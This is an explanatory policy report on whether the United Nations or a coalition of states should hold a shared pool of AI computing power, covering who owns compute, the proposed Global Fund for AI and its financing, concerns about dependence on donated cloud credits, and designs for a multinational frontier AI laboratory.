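# Should the United Nations or another public body hold a large pool of AI computing power?

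## What AI computing power is, who holds it, and what a public pool would be

Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the capacity of machines to carry out the calculations behind artificial intelligence (AI). It comes from specialised chips, kept by the thousand in data centres, and a handful of mostly American companies own most of them. Several proposals would give the United Nations (UN), or a new organisation founded by a group of states, a large share of this compute to use for the general good.

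Some proposals would give poorer countries and public researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. Others would have governments build the most capable AI together, or would use public control of the chips to slow AI development. Critics reply that a state or donor could use such a body for its own ends, that disputes among its members could stop it from acting, and that so much capability is dangerous no matter who controls it.

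In this debate, a pool of compute is computing power that one body owns, leases or controls and assigns to users by its own rules. A prosocial body is an organisation whose mandate is the general good rather than profit or one state's advantage. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such a body would follow that mandate.

### Chips, training and running

A current AI system is essentially a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which a computer has adjusted until the system performs well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to making one: data, algorithms (the procedures that process the data) and compute (the computing power that runs the algorithms). All three need skilled people.

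Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units, which engineers designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began using them for AI around 2010 to 2012, and over the following decade the compute behind notable systems doubled roughly every six months. Most of that growth came from developers buying more chips. Chips also improved, but the computing power a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. Developers had good reason to buy more, because error on the training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. They predict less reliably when a system will acquire a particular skill.

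Developers use compute for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights by running enormous amounts of data through it, and a single training run for a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips at once. Inference, or running the finished model, takes far fewer chips for each copy, perhaps a few dozen by the estimate of Sastry and colleagues. But a popular service runs many copies, and Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its workload. The balance is different at the companies that build the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other.

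The computing power a public body would need depends on whether it wants to run existing models or train new ones. A health ministry that wants an existing model to answer questions in local languages needs a modest number of chips running continuously. An organisation that wants to train a rival to the best commercial models needs one very large block of closely connected machines. The same money could buy many small sites or one large block, but the small sites that suit the ministry would be of little use for training such a model.

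### Why compute can be pooled or withheld

Anyone who obtains a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can use it without depriving anyone else, and the original owner has no practical way to take it back. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make chips different.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable. A leading AI data centre covers several football fields and needs its own arrangements for power and cooling, so people can usually find it using satellite images or permit records. Compute is also excludable, because anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent it from someone who does, and the possessor can refuse, if necessary by disconnecting it. Chips are easy to count, and their speed, memory and connections are easy to measure, whereas nobody has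 a good measure of talent. Very few firms can make chips. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists three steps in the supply chain at which a single company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in Europe for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia for manufacture, and NVIDIA in the United States for design.

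An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite images also can't show what a data centre's chips are calculating. To find that out, an inspector needs the owner's records or a way to monitor the work, which raises privacy problems.

Compute is also rivalrous, meaning that one user's share is unavailable to others while it is in use. Economists call a good a private good if it is both rivalrous and excludable, meaning that people can be kept from using it, so "commons" is a slightly awkward word for compute. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where keeping people out is costly and each person's use leaves less for the rest. Compute has only the second of those features. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) nonetheless applies Ostrom's framework to compute,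 arguing that a commons depends on who holds the right to decide, not on how hard it is to keep people out. That seems right, but it is uncomfortable for any public pool, which could easily keep people out, so anyone left without machine time would have been refused it.

The ability to deny access to chips is also a risk to the pool, because a supplier could refuse to sell to the public body as easily as the body could turn users away.

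### Who holds it in late 2026

According to the UN panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15% was in China, and 10% was in all other countries. These figures exclude secret and small installations. The shares are also by location rather than ownership, and American cloud companies often build abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to the panel's report, the large cloud companies spent roughly $150 billion on capital investment in 2023 and are projected to spend $770 billion in 2026.

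The companies best known for AI often rent their hardware from cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. To compare holdings of different chips, analysts convert them into the equivalent number of H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. One per cent of that total would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

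Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest single site in November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, but these estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so the order of the two is uncertain. Measured by computing capacity instead of electricity, Colossus 2 is the world's largest site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

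These numbers go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, though slower than in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the total stock had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A public body would therefore have to keep buying to hold a large share of the world's compute. If it started with 10% and bought nothing more, at that rate it would hold less than 4% a year later and about 1.5% the year after that.

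Smaller public pools exist, each serving one country or region. The United States has its National AI Research Resource, Britain has a similar scheme, and the European Union shares supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme.

### What it means to hold compute

A body could hold compute in at least four ways, and proposals do not always make clear which one they intend.

A public body could own the chips and operate the data centre, as Google does. It could lease machines from a cloud company, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic get most of theirs. It could hold credits, which are prepaid time on a company's machines, and pass them on to users. Or it could own nothing and have the legal or technical power to decide who may use other people's machines. Sastry and colleagues explore one such mechanism, which would require several parties to consent to risky training runs.

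In practice, these arrangements differ in who can stop the machines. No landlord can shut down an owner's machines, but the host state, the country where the data centre stands, can still intervene through its police or courts. A leaseholder depends on a contract and on the company's willingness to honour it under pressure from its own government. Credits are the quickest to set up, since they need no new institution and draw on the cloud companies' experience, but Sastry and colleagues point out that they can reinforce the power of the largest providers. Countries other than the United States and China would then depend more on foreign firms. Control of access appears to cost the least, but it works only to the extent that the states concerned are ready to enforce it.

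Even ownership can be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company, not the tenant, and notes that outside investors own parts of some data centres while other data centres serve as security for loans. A public body that announced it "had" 100,000 chips could mean that it owned them outright, owned them jointly with investors, had pledged them as security for a loan, or only rented them.

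### Three purposes

Whoever allocates compute influences which AI systems exist, when, and who controls them, and the aims of the various proposals stem from this. Sastry and colleagues list four ways a policymaker might use that influence: to favour beneficial kinds of AI over others, to redistribute AI development and use across or within countries, to change the overall pace of progress, or to join with others in a single very large AI project. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable, and present them as options to study.

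For a public pool, the list reduces to three purposes. The first is sharing compute, which covers both favouring good uses and redistributing access, because in each case the body hands out machine time and people disagree about who should get it. The second is building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, through a joint project. The third is changing the pace of AI development, which in most proposals means limiting it, for instance through a compute reserve that would buy advanced chips and release them at a chosen rate.

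These purposes require conflicting uses of the same machines. A body that shares compute succeeds when all its chips are in use on people's projects. A frontier laboratory would want most of the pool to itself for months at a time, and a body meant to limit development might succeed by leaving chips switched off. Each purpose therefore needs its own argument. Evidence that African universities lack chips, for example, does not show that an international laboratory should build the world's most powerful model.

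### The UN is not one actor

Saying that the UN should hold the pool doesn't specify which part of the UN would do so. The UN's main parts differ in who votes, who pays and whether their decisions are binding.

| Part of the UN | What it is | What a pool there could look like |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 member states with one vote each. It approves the UN's budget and can create new bodies, but most of its resolutions do not bind states. | A new programme, set up by resolution and answerable to the whole membership |
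| Security Council | Fifteen states, of which five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and have a veto. Its decisions on peace and security can bind every member. | Enforcement of limits on AI development, more plausibly than day-to-day management of machines |
| Secretariat | The UN's own staff under the Secretary-General, working to mandates from the member states | An office that buys or leases compute and assigns it |
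| Specialised agencies | Legally separate organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets, such as the World Health Organization | A new agency for AI, or a new task for an existing one |
| Trust funds | Accounts that hold voluntary contributions for a stated purpose | Money for credits or leased machines, as the proposed Global Fund for AI might provide |

The United States and China, which have 90% of the computing power in the panel's count, have two of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. A majority there could create a pool, but it could not require either country, or the companies based in them, to supply computing power. The Security Council could in principle impose obligations, but both countries can veto its decisions. A substantial UN pool would need at least the tolerance of the United States, where most of the machines and the main chip designer are, and any binding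 limit would need China's as well.

A group of states could also sign a treaty to create and fund an institution outside the UN, as European governments did with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. This is why several quite different plans are loosely called "CERN for AI". The founders could write their own voting rules, but they would still have to buy their chips from the same few firms.

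The scientific panel shows why the distinction between parts matters. The General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025, but its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, as the United Nations (2026) stressed when it released the panel's report. The report also carries a notice that it does not represent the UN's views. The suggestion that coalitions of countries may have to pool compute, money and talent therefore comes from 40 scientists and does not commit any government.

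### Capture, misuse and concentration of power

Critics of a public pool have three separate dangers in mind, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

A public body is captured when a state, a donor, a supplier or its own staff steer it towards their interests and away from its mandate. Suppose a chip company donates the pool's first machines and lends the engineers who write the pool's technical standards. If those standards fit only that company's chips, the company has captured the pool's purchasing policy, possibly without breaking any rules.

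Misuse is the use of the pool for harm or for purposes outside its mandate, whether by the people who run it or by those they give access to. Even an honest allocation committee could grant machine time to a team that searches hospital software for security flaws and then uses what it finds to extort money from the hospitals. The underlying difficulty, according to the panel's report, is that the same ability in an AI model lets defenders repair a flaw and attackers exploit it.

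Power is concentrated when so few people or organizations hold a capability that others can no longer check how they use it. This can happen even when the body holding the compute has not been captured and its users are honest. If forty governments ran their health advice lines on one pool, its director could threaten to cut off any of them, and they would have reason to be careful what they said about the director even before any threat. The United Nations panel raises a similar worry about the present holders when it mentions the coercive power that comes with being able to withdraw compute. Whether a public pool would reduce or worsen this concentration depends a good deal on its size. A pool with 2% of the world's compute would be one more holder alongside the five companies that own 71%, while a pool with most of the world's compute would replace those companies as the dominant holder.

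## The case for a shared pool for poorer countries and public-interest work

Cloud companies will rent computing power to almost anyone who can pay. The argument for a shared public pool starts with the researchers in many countries who cannot afford it, and with work that no one will pay for even though its benefits would exceed its cost.

### What the market leaves out

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily keep from those who haven't paid. Chips are not public goods, but researchers can use them to make public goods. Suppose a university in Malawi wants to train a model that recognises cassava diseases from phone photographs, and to give it away. Farmers in a dozen countries would gain, but the university would earn nothing from them, so it could not outbid a company that wants the same machines for targeting advertisements,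 and no bank would lend it the money. The Malawian government might pay, but most of the farmers live elsewhere, so it has good reason to wait for its neighbours to pay, and they can reason the same way. A body that many states fund together can take into account the benefit to all of them.

Poorer countries also have very little hardware of their own. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, reports that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country. Most such clusters lack AI chips, so the ranking is only a rough guide to AI computing power. *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution*, from the UN Development Programme, reports that Africa has less than 2% of the world's data-centre capacity and that only 5% of the continent's AI innovators have the computing power they need.

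Renting from abroad is possible but expensive. The Advisory Body mentions a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a three-month training run, and reckons that owning the chips would have cost many times less. That comparison presumably counts only three months' share of the chips' cost, which is fair if others use the chips for the rest of their working life. A pool could find those users. It could also link existing supercomputers, which can stand idle between peaks, so that people elsewhere can use the spare hours. The Advisory Body admits that this is awkward in practice, since the machines differ and some of their regular jobs, such as weather forecasts, cannot wait.

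Someone could accept all this and still object that it doesn't require a pool. Donors could give the university money to rent machines for the cassava model at the market price. Cash is also more flexible, and the university might sensibly spend it on photographs of diseased leaves instead. Supporters of a pool can reply that a body buying for fifty countries should get better prices than one university, and that suppliers would find such a body harder to drop as a customer. They must still concede that a pool supplying only chips would remove one of several obstacles of roughly equal weight. The Advisory Body itself regards compute as worthless without skilled people and data. In its 2024 survey, experts rated the barriers that keep poorer countries from benefiting from AI. Access to compute scored 4.44 out of 5, communications infrastructure 4.46, and the ability to train model developers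 4.38. Only about 70 people answered, so the order of the three means little.

### Putting defensive work first

A public body could also use the pool to favour projects that make the world safer. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the policy of speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. The policy is based on the assumption that societies can seldom stop a technology for good but can often influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a method for making vaccines quickly is far more useful if it arrives the year before a dangerous virus appears than the year after.

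A public pool could give machine time first to work that reduces risk. Projects with priority would get results sooner, because machine time used by one project is unavailable to others. This is one way to favour beneficial kinds of AI over others, the first use of compute that Sastry and colleagues list.

Cyber defence illustrates why the market may not do this work unaided. Hospitals, banks and water companies rely on much free software that volunteers maintain. An AI model could search that code for security flaws and draft repairs, which would make everyone who runs the software safer, whether or not they had paid. But the volunteers have no budget for this, and a criminal who finds a flaw first can use it for extortion. Biological defence has the same problem, because companies earn little from preventing pandemics. Researchers could use AI to look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage samples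 or to design vaccines against whole families of viruses.

The policy would be hard to apply because some research helps both defenders and attackers. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape immunity helps vaccine designers but could also help someone building a weapon, so an allocation committee would have to decide who may see the results as well as which projects to support. More computing power may also do little for defenders who are limited by other things. If hospitals take months to install software fixes, finding flaws faster would mainly lengthen the list of known flaws. Defenders also gain little if attackers can rent equally good tools in the same week.

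Giving priority to cyber and biological defence would also conflict with giving priority to poor countries. Many of the laboratories best placed to do defensive work are probably in rich countries, so a committee that ranked projects by how much they reduce risk would fund different people from one that ranked them by need. The UN proposals rank by need. The Advisory Body's fund would support safety-testing tools that small developers could use instead of building their own, but neither the Advisory Body nor the Secretary-General proposes reserving computing time for defence.

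### How the proposal reached the General Assembly

The Advisory Body made two recommendations that involve compute. It proposed a network of UN-affiliated centres, ideally one or two in each region, that would offer training, data and computing time to researchers and social entrepreneurs. It also proposed a global fund for AI, which would collect money and donated services from governments and companies and distribute them, partly through the network. The fund's stated aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide".

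The Advisory Body had in mind a relatively modest fund that could pay for a minimum of shared machines. Developers could use them to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language, or to adapt existing open-source models with local data. Users would book time and pay a reasonable fee towards running costs. The Advisory Body expressly did not promise access to computing power "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". It proposed a "distributed-CERN" spread across many states, and described the network as a catalyst for national and regional capacity and "not as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data".

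Some of these limits were political. The experts reported that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, and the experts confined themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

Member states took up the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1. They asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to suggest innovative and voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, but did not create a fund. Because the financing had to be voluntary, it could not come from the dues that all members owe.

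### The Secretary-General's plan

Guterres responded in July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). It sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" and matches each tier to the kind of funding it might attract.

| Tier | Computing power and skills | Likely sources of finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Little compute, unreliable electricity and internet, very few experts, usually no national AI strategy | The country's own revenue, aid and philanthropy |
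| 1: AI experimenters | Basic machines in universities or government institutions, first trials in health, education and farming | Mostly the same, since private lenders remain very hard to attract |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or mid-sized clusters, some start-ups, stronger university courses | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and public-private partnerships |
| 3: AI-enabled | National computing platforms, access to advanced cloud systems, AI in wide use | A similar mix, with more private investment |
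| 4: AI developers | Enough domestic compute to train large general-purpose models | Largely private shares and loans |

The proposed Global Fund for AI would focus on tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. Commercial growth alone is least likely to help there, because returns are too low to attract enough private investment. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

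The fund would aim to give these countries a "minimum irreducible capacity", which Guterres defines as a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and some international collaboration. A country with this capacity could run pilot projects in its public services, build datasets in its own languages, write informed regulations and contribute usefully to negotiations about AI standards. It would normally have a national AI centre to manage the shared machines and run training. Its developers would adapt models that others had trained. The country would not be able to train a large model from scratch, and the plan does not require this.

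Under the plan, this minimum should be of similar scale in every country at the start, with some allowance for population and income, but the plan gives no number of chips. A country of 100 million people might therefore start with little more than a country of one million, which makes sense for a training centre but much less sense for a public service meant for everyone.

Guterres suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years and help some advance towards tier 2. The UN counts 92 members as least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. If they all took equal shares, each would get about $11 million to $33 million to cover teachers, data and planning as well as computers.

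The 2025 plan proposes a fund for small amounts of computing capacity in many countries, rather than a single large pool that could train a leading model or give its director power over forty governments. It moves a little further from pooling than the Advisory Body did in 2024, when it put shared machines for developers in several countries first among the fund's uses. The 2025 plan gives most of its attention to a basic capacity inside each country. National sites are harder for any one party to switch off, and local staff learn by running them. But they lose much of the saving from sharing, because a small country may not have enough users to keep even a modest cluster busy.

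Under the United Nations plan, an existing agent would handle the fund's daily administration, and a steering committee would make operational decisions. The committee would include donors, UN agencies, representatives of the receiving countries and others. Independent technical panels would assess each investment. A separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, without letting commercial interests dominate. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and it would close once it had met its goals. It is unclear from the plan whether the fund would be independent in practice or run by the donors on its steering committee.

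### Who would pay

Voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies would be the backbone. Because public budgets are tight, Guterres added several less usual sources.

Large technology platforms could together donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, raising $100 million to $500 million for every trillion dollars of transactions. The proposed model is the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health organisation. The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because governments make passengers pay the ticket charge, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time. Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar donations, and development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants.

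Donor governments could also sign binding pledges lasting ten to twenty years, and investors could provide the money at once by buying bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding over five years this way. Borrowing suits vaccines because a vaccinated child stays protected while the donors pay. It would also suit power lines and buildings. But chips go out of date within a few years, so donors could still be paying for them more than a decade after they were scrapped.

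Another option is debt relief. A creditor would cancel part of what a country owes, and the country would spend an equivalent amount on AI infrastructure and skills. This helps most when the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it would not have, it takes on a new spending commitment but gets very little new money to meet it.

Guterres takes the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model for controlling how countries use the grants. The fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and releases money as countries reach agreed targets. AI capacity is harder to count than patients on treatment, and some of the obvious targets can be met without much progress. Many governments that already have an AI strategy have no clear plan for carrying it out, according to the same document. Paying governments to publish a strategy would therefore achieve little.

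Two other parts of the plan need much less money. Funders would share information on a common platform to avoid paying for the same thing twice. A matching service would connect companies offering free or cheap computing time with countries that want it.

### What has happened since

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. He described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). It is about a day and a half of the large cloud companies' projected capital spending for 2026.

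In July the UN's scientific panel lent some support to the idea of pooling. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the panel's view that advanced AI is increasingly beyond the reach of single states and requires "coalitions of countries or major stakeholders" to combine data, capital, compute, energy and talent. According to UN News (2026), the panel also found that countries need investment in infrastructure, education and institutions to use AI on their own terms. McNeil treats the Global Fund as the panel's answer to both problems. The fund is much better suited to providing basic infrastructure, because it helps tier 0 countries open their first AI centres. A coalition that wanted advanced AI would have to put a great deal of compute in one place, which the fund does not do.

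No government or company appears to have announced a contribution to the Global Fund by early December 2026, though a small pledge could easily have gone unreported. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the fund.

Money for similar purposes has gone elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026) reported a September pledge of US$1 billion (the headline uses Singapore dollars) to improve access to AI, with no evident link to the UN fund. Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026) reported that Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, wants a separate $10 billion African fund to anchor a wider $50 billion. Guterres warned in 2025 that several AI funds had announced large sums without saying where the money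 would come from, and that competing funds might duplicate one another's work.

The largest current effort backed by a UN agency is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which UNDP and the African Development Bank launched in Nairobi in February 2026. The launch announcement, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (eTrade for all, 2026), described mobilising up to $10 billion and creating 40 million jobs by 2035. By October, UNDP (2026) was describing $1 billion a year over the next decade and a contribution to 25 million jobs. The partners will begin with five countries and plan to reach twenty by the end of 2027. In each, they will study where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together to pay for them.

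UNDP describes the initiative as "orchestrating" capital that governments, development banks and private investors already hold, and it is still inviting them to join. The initiative is therefore not a $10 billion fund, despite its name. It is also not strictly a compute programme, because it promises results such as spoken advice for farmers and decision support in clinics, much of which the partners could deliver on rented machines.

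UNDP's work on computing infrastructure itself is much smaller. Between 2020 and 2024 it invested $4.5 million in solar-hybrid power systems. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* reports that these systems now support computing and digital services in Kenya, Rwanda, Malawi, South Africa, Togo and Zambia. Its AI Hub for Sustainable Development, backed by the Italian government, brings African developers together with European companies. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* describes a statement of intent between Italian institutions and African partners, including the Africa Compute Fund, to work on energy-efficient AI infrastructure. These projects are useful, but they don't give the UN a pool of compute that a researcher in a poor country could apply to use.

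### Would donated compute deepen dependence?

McNeil, who studies the politics of AI governance at McMaster University in Canada, thinks the Global Fund could strengthen the companies whose dominance worries the UN's own panel. Countries can't adopt AI quickly without chips, cloud services, models and training, and a few firms supply most of these. A government may have a domestic company build its data centre and still depend on NVIDIA for chips, on Microsoft or Amazon for cloud services and on OpenAI for models. If such firms also supply the fund with donated computing time and expertise, the receiving countries get access to AI but the firms keep control of it. McNeil adds that the Advisory Body's warnings about corporate concentration had largely disappeared by the time member states adopted the Global Digital Compact.

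The United Nations plan contains more support for this objection than McNeil draws from it. Under the matching service, companies would supply compute credits and other help without a profit or at a discount, and would gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools" in return. This is a sensible commercial bargain, but it also gives suppliers customers who find it hard to leave. A university that builds its courses and data storage around one company's free credits faces a large bill when the credits run out, and another if it tries to move. Dominant firms are already partners in this kind of work. allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google joined UNDP's AI Hub, the African Development Bank and the training company Apolitical in offering free AI courses to African officials. Free courses do not prove dependence,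 but Google sells tools that the trained officials may later buy.

The best reply is that McNeil's argument applies much more to gifts of computing time than to gifts of money. With money, a national centre can buy its own machines, choose between suppliers and run open models, whose weights anyone may download. Once it has the weights, the developer can't withdraw them or raise the price, and staff who have learned to adapt one open model can adapt another. Parts of the plan support this approach. Guterres wants each country to have some infrastructure of its own, partly to strengthen national autonomy, and he favours open-source and shared models over proprietary ones with costly licences. Even without the fund, a health ministry in a tier 0 country is not independent of the large technology companies today, since it must either rent computing power from them at full price or go without.

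This answers much of the objection but not all of it. The centre's chips would still come from NVIDIA or one of a few rivals, and the plan expects the poorest countries to supplement a very small local capacity with cloud services. Open models remain available only while somebody keeps releasing new ones. Much therefore depends on how the fund is filled. If donated credits from two or three companies made up most of the $3 billion, McNeil would be largely right. Credits that users can spend with several providers would do less harm than a gift tied to one, and requiring projects to keep their data and models in portable form would help further.

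McNeil is also right that spreading AI and reducing the concentration of power over it are different goals. The Global Fund could give every poor country a working AI centre and still leave the five largest owners with almost the same share of the world's computing power.

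## The case for an international laboratory that builds frontier AI

A country that adapts other people's models still depends on whoever trains the next ones. Some proposals would therefore have a group of states train frontier models in a laboratory they fund and govern together. Such a laboratory would need far more money than the Global Fund for AI hopes to raise, and most of its computers would have to be in a few places.

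### Why states might build frontier AI together

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that training a model costs the same for one country as for thirty, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. States that split the training bill can each have the model for a fraction of the price.

That cost is growing quickly. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. If twenty countries split the cost of the 2028 cluster equally, each would pay about $1 billion, but they would soon need a bigger one. The projections extend past trends and may be too low. Their figure for a leading run in 2026 is about $1.1 billion, whereas Anthropic's chief executive had expected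 $5 billion to $10 billion.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a government that avoids the bill by using models others have trained must choose between dependency and weakness. If its hospitals and ministries run on American or Chinese models, the supplier's government could cut off service or hold back the best versions. If it limits its use of AI to avoid this, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. Open models make this choice less stark. Abecassis and colleagues concede that such models may be good enough for many commercial purposes. Their case therefore rests partly on a prediction that security agencies in the leading states will press companies not to release the weights of models that could help people make weapons.

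Supporters also think a joint laboratory would have a better claim to make decisions that affect everyone, because a company answers mainly to its shareholders and a national project answers to one government. This matters most to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), worries that a single country that controlled such systems could become a dictatorship over the rest of the world. If several governments shared control, each would have reason to insist on checks, because each would fear domination by the others.

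The remaining arguments concern safety. Developers who fear that a rival will overtake them have a reason to skip tests, so a single laboratory that replaced several could be more careful. It would also have fewer sets of model weights to protect from theft, and it could stop when something looked dangerous. MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better systems faster and faster.

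These safety arguments hold only if the joint laboratory has no close rivals. Suppose fifteen countries open a laboratory that competes with Google and OpenAI. The race would have another competitor, thieves would have another target, and the companies would carry on if the new laboratory paused for three months. The laboratory wouldn't slow the race, though sharing costs and reducing dependence would still be good reasons to build it.

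### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

People use "CERN for AI" to mean several kinds of institution, and much of the case for a frontier laboratory does not apply to the others.

A general computing centre gives outside researchers machine time and largely lets them choose their projects. The European Union's EuroHPC programme works roughly this way. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in its eight machines, most of them from older generations. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Many small projects can share machines like EuroHPC's, but those machines were not equipped to train a frontier model.

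A public-goods laboratory makes things that are useful to everyone but that companies have little reason to produce. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, gives as examples tests of model robustness, tools for auditors, and datasets for detecting harmful bias. Such a laboratory might also help scientists use AI in their own fields. Reddel and Pataki write in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier proposals in Europe focused on this.

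A safety laboratory studies how frontier models fail and how to control them, usually without building any. It needs companies' permission to examine their models, and Chatham House expects this to be a serious difficulty. Companies want to keep their designs secret, and their findings reach outsiders late. Safety researchers who move to a public institute also lose daily contact with the people building the systems. Governments could make access compulsory, and some are moving toward this. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a body could inspect models without training its own.

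A frontier laboratory trains the most capable general-purpose models itself, so it can study them without asking a company. But it needs tens of billions of dollars and has to keep up with companies that spend more. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, predicts that such a laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies unless governments also agreed on a pause. The essay favors governments pushing instead for an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

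### Four designs

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European laboratory in a report by Juijn and colleagues and in its sequel, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). Abecassis and colleagues, writing for an Oxford research group, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) call for a single laboratory for the whole world. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is named after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

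| Design | Members | Money | Compute | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | European Union and associated states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada; others could join later | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | 200,000 "superchips" of two AI chips each, on one to five campuses | Partly weighted by investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions |
| Oxford blueprint | "Bridge powers", not named | No budget; members share costs in money or in kind | Members' existing and planned machines, with a few core sites | No rule |
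| MAGIC | Any state that signs the treaty, perhaps starting with the United States and China | No budget | One highly secure site in a neutral country | No rule |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight allies as founders; other countries and companies can invest | Members buy shares; no total | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | In proportion to shares, of which the United States holds 52% |

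CERN for AI and the Oxford blueprint would leave existing companies free to compete. Members of MAGIC would have to forbid comparable training outside the project. Members of Intelsat for AGI would have to do the same, except for training that Intelsat for AGI approved.

### A European laboratory

Juijn and colleagues estimate that CERN for AI would cost €31.5 billion over three years. This includes €13 billion for chips, €5 billion for the connections between them, and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical equipment. Another €4.5 billion would cover a staff of 3,000 at an average of €500,000 a year each, and the rest would go to energy and other running costs. They insist on no more than five campuses, because chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly and long distances slow them down. They expect each member state to want a site, which they regard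 as a waste of public money.

The laboratory was sized to match the leading companies in 2026, but those companies have since outgrown it. Its campuses would together draw about 470 megawatts, less than half of what the hardware at Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw. AI chips also last only about four years, so the members would face another large bill soon after paying the first.

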